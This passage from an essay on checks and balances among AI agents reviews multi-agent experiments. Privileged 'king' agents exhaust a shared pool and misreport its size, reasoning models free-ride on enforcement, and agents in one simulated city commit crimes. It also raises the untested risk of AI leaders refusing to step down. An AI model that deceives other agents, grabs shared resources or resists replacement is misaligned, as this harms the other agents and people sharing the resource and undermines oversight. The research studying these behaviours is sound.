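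The Foresight Institute takes the US Constitution as its main precedent for checks and balances among AIs. The Constitution shows that separate institutions can restrain one another for a long time. It is a weaker precedent for several equal AIs with the same job, because the Constitutional Convention considered a plural executive and rejected it.

### Experiments with groups of language models

Some researchers have begun to test how groups of language models, the AIs behind chatbots, share influence and resources. The experiments are small, and most of the models tested are now well behind the best, but the results can show whether groups of equals tend to stay equal.

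In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave coding, planning and reasoning tasks to groups of 8 to 512 agents. Every agent in a group used the same model, instructions and tools. Across 1.5 million interactions, a minority of agents did a disproportionate share of the work, and the imbalance grew with group size. In the largest groups, the most active tenth did about 34 per cent of the work, compared with the 10 per cent they would have done under an equal split.

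Venkatesh and Cui attribute this to how agents choose which of their colleagues' ideas to work on. The chance that an agent picks an idea is proportional to x^β, where x is the number of responses the idea has already received. When β is 1, an idea with eight responses is four times as likely to attract the next one as an idea with two. Agents whose ideas attract early attention therefore tend to stay central. This shows that identical AIs can have unequal influence, though the busiest agents gained no authority over the rest. The effect was also weakest in the smallest groups, which are the closest to a council.

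Borah (2026) tested what happens when one agent has more power from the start in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four copies of the same model shared a pool worth 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to 120 dollars, so together they could take 60 dollars a round without shrinking a full pool. Each three-dollar unit earned the agent who took it a net 25 cents that round and cost each of the others 75 cents. In the "boss" version, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In the "king" version, that agent could also take everything that remained. In the final version, the king could also misstate the size of the pool to the others.

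The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, survival fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could misreport. Borah ran each version only five times per model, so the figures for individual models are rough, but the overall pattern is strong. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, yet its groups still collapsed in the full game. The weaker agents had no way to punish the king, so noticing his lies did not help them. Boix and Svolik made a similar point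 about dictators' allies.

Borah gave one agent its privileges, so the experiment shows the effects of unequal power but doesn't test whether equals would drift towards it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by letting agents choose a leader. In 640 simulations, groups of 8 or 20 agents shared a resource for up to six rounds. In some groups, four candidates with different attitudes proposed policies, and the other agents elected one candidate each round. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still decided how much to take.

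Faulkner and colleagues found that groups of AI agents with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total and survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without a leader. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes. The researchers also counted how often agents referred to each other or named who should speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, these counts did not differ significantly between the group-minded and competitive candidates, so influence stayed spread out even though one agent led. The harvest was less equal than under a permanent group-minded leader, partly because competitive candidates sometimes took large amounts.

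These results favour a leader whom the group can replace. They do not show that a leader would accept being replaced, because agents voted again every round and leaders could not cancel the election. The experiment therefore left out what mattered most in Rome, the refusal of commanders to step down.

The two experiments also had different results for groups without a leader. In Borah's experiment, groups of equal GPT-4o agents always kept the pool going for twelve rounds, but in Faulkner and colleagues' game no leaderless group of eight lasted all six rounds. Borah's agents knew that the pool would double, whereas in the other game it grew by a random factor between one and three. So whether equal AIs can manage without a leader may depend a good deal on how predictable their task is.

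Borah describes a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could pay to punish members who did not contribute to a common fund. Models designed to reason at length opted out of paying for punishment and contributed less to the fund. Members of an AI council might likewise free-ride on one another's enforcement, as a dictator's colleagues do.

Emergence AI tested a broader kind of self-government in its Emergence World project. Each simulated city had ten agents, which could manage resources, put up public buildings and vote on laws (Riethmüller, *Research simulation*). The company ran five simulations, each with a different model in charge (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). The agents running on Grok committed 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's society was the safest. One simulation per model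 is too few to rank the models reliably, but the contrast suggests that filling every seat on a council with the same model is risky, because the outcome depends on that model's character. Borah's groups also used copies of a single model, so it remains untested whether a mixed group would restrain its worst member or follow it.
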